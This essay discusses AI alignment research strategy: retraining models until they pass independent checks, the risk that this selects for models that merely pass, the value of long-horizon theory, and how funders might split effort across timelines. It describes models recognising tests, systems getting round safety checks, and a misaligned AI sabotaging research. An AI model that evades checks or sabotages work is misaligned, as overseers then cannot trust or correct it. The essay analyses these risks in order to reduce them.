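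Under this plan, developers fine-tune a model with established techniques such as RLHF and constitutional AI. They then examine it with several largely independent methods, including interpretability tools, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. If they find a warning sign, they look for the likely cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Anthropic expects that this would succeed after fairly few attempts and that a model which passed would very probably be well aligned, though it says it isn't certain of either.

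Anthropic admits a weakness in the plan. Developers who retrain a model until it passes may be selecting for models that are good at passing. Suppose that half of all training attempts produce a well-aligned model and 1% produce a badly aligned one that passes every check, while the checks catch the rest. Developers will need about two attempts to get a pass, and about 2% of the models that pass will be dangerous. If only 5% of attempts produce a well-aligned model, they will need about 17 attempts, and about 17% of the models that pass will be dangerous. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of alignment when it follows many failures. It is weaker still if developers adjust the training to avoid the signs their checks detect.

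Anthropic thinks developers with six or more excellent checks might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but with two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could let a dangerous model through. What OpenAI did in autumn 2026 resembled one repetition. It caught GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, trained further and released GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of recognising tests. Selection of this kind would produce that result, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did in this case.

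The plan leaves more room for rival methods than it seems to, because it needs checks that fail in different ways. A weak method can be useful if it detects what stronger ones miss. Anthropic's evidence that such checks can work includes an exercise in which researchers used dictionary learning, a family of techniques that includes sparse autoencoders, to discover facts about a model that ordinary tests had not shown. The plan disadvantages methods that would need many years of theoretical work before anyone could use them.

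Anthropic also expects the plan to stop working eventually. Once systems reason much better than people, they may get round the checks in ways no human tester would think of, and existing training methods may no longer align them. Anthropic hopes that by then somewhat less capable AI systems will be doing much of the safety research. So even this case for concentrating on existing methods relies on somebody developing better ones later.

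### Whether AI systems would finish the work

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, uses the same expectation to defend work that people have no hope of finishing in time. If AI systems soon do much of the research on alignment, they can continue lines of work that people have described clearly, even very incomplete ones. Without such descriptions, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgment about what to study. Nesov concludes that it can be reasonable to work on things that human researchers alone could not make practical for decades, such as decision theory and the theory of intelligent agents.

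The argument can apply even if powerful AI is near, but it assumes that AI systems will take up the unfinished work, that they will do it well, and that the human contribution will make enough difference to justify neglecting more urgent tasks. Readers of Nesov's essay questioned all three assumptions.

Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI systems will pursue a line of research only if the people in charge, or the systems they defer to, choose it. An approach that companies' leaders don't respect may get no attention from their AI systems, and the earlier work on it would be wasted. On this view, its supporters should spend much of their time making their reasoning credible to others. John Wentworth disagreed. He argued that several companies compete and sell access to models close to the best available, so researchers elsewhere can direct those models themselves. Others doubted that this would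 last. Companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research or restrict access to models that had become dangerous. If progress accelerated, outsiders working with models a few months old could also be far behind.

AI systems might also continue the work badly. A misaligned system could sabotage it, and an honest one could produce arguments that look convincing but fail for systems much more capable than itself. Theoretical work is especially at risk because there may be no experiment to reveal the error. People who have already struggled with a problem should be better at spotting a false solution, which is another reason to have such people. But if nobody can tell good work from bad, producing it faster won't help much.

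Chen and colleagues' tests of automated researchers offer Nesov some indirect support. The agents mostly refined established techniques unless someone told them to try more novel ones, so human direction does seem to matter. However, they worked on problems with benchmarks that returned a score, so their success is only weak evidence that they could complete an unfinished theory of intelligent agents.

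Charbel-Raphaël, another reader, accepted that a half-finished paper would be more useful to an AI researcher than nothing, but thought that short timelines reduce the value of such work by about a factor of ten. It also takes time away from work on current models or policy, and if the theory is mistaken, passing it on could entrench bad ideas. He added that people already doing this kind of research have an obvious motive to believe Nesov's argument. Their motive doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to examine it carefully.

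### Dividing effort when nobody knows the deadline

Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, so a funder has to consider both short and long timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends weighing how likely each timeline is and how much good a strategy would do in it. The table gives invented values for one extra researcher.

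| When powerful AI arrives | Improving existing methods | Long-horizon research |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | 10 | 1 |
| Much later | 2 | 10 |

The 1 is based on Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten. The 2 is based on the view that, given more time, other people would probably make many of the same improvements, or developers would change the systems that needed those improvements. With these values, improving existing methods is the better choice if powerful AI has more than a 47% chance of arriving soon. If Nesov is right that AI systems would put unfinished work to good use, the 1 might become a 4, which would raise the threshold to 57%.

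In a discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant put the chance that AI fully automates AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and about 50% within five. The same person thinks work aimed at short timelines does more good, partly because fewer people are doing it now and partly because a world that has changed less is easier to plan for. Others give much lower probabilities. At 50%, the better choice differs between the two versions of the table, so a funder would need to know the values more precisely than anyone does. If returns diminish as more people join, funding both kinds of work would be reasonable.

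A deadline should also change what a funder asks of long-horizon projects. If people can't finish a method in time, they can still state the problem precisely, record which approaches failed and why, and work out how to recognise a correct solution. Jurkovic suggests postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI has made engineering much easier, which would free people for these tasks. A funder could check each year whether a capable researcher from another group, or an AI agent, can take the work further using only the written record, without help from the original team.
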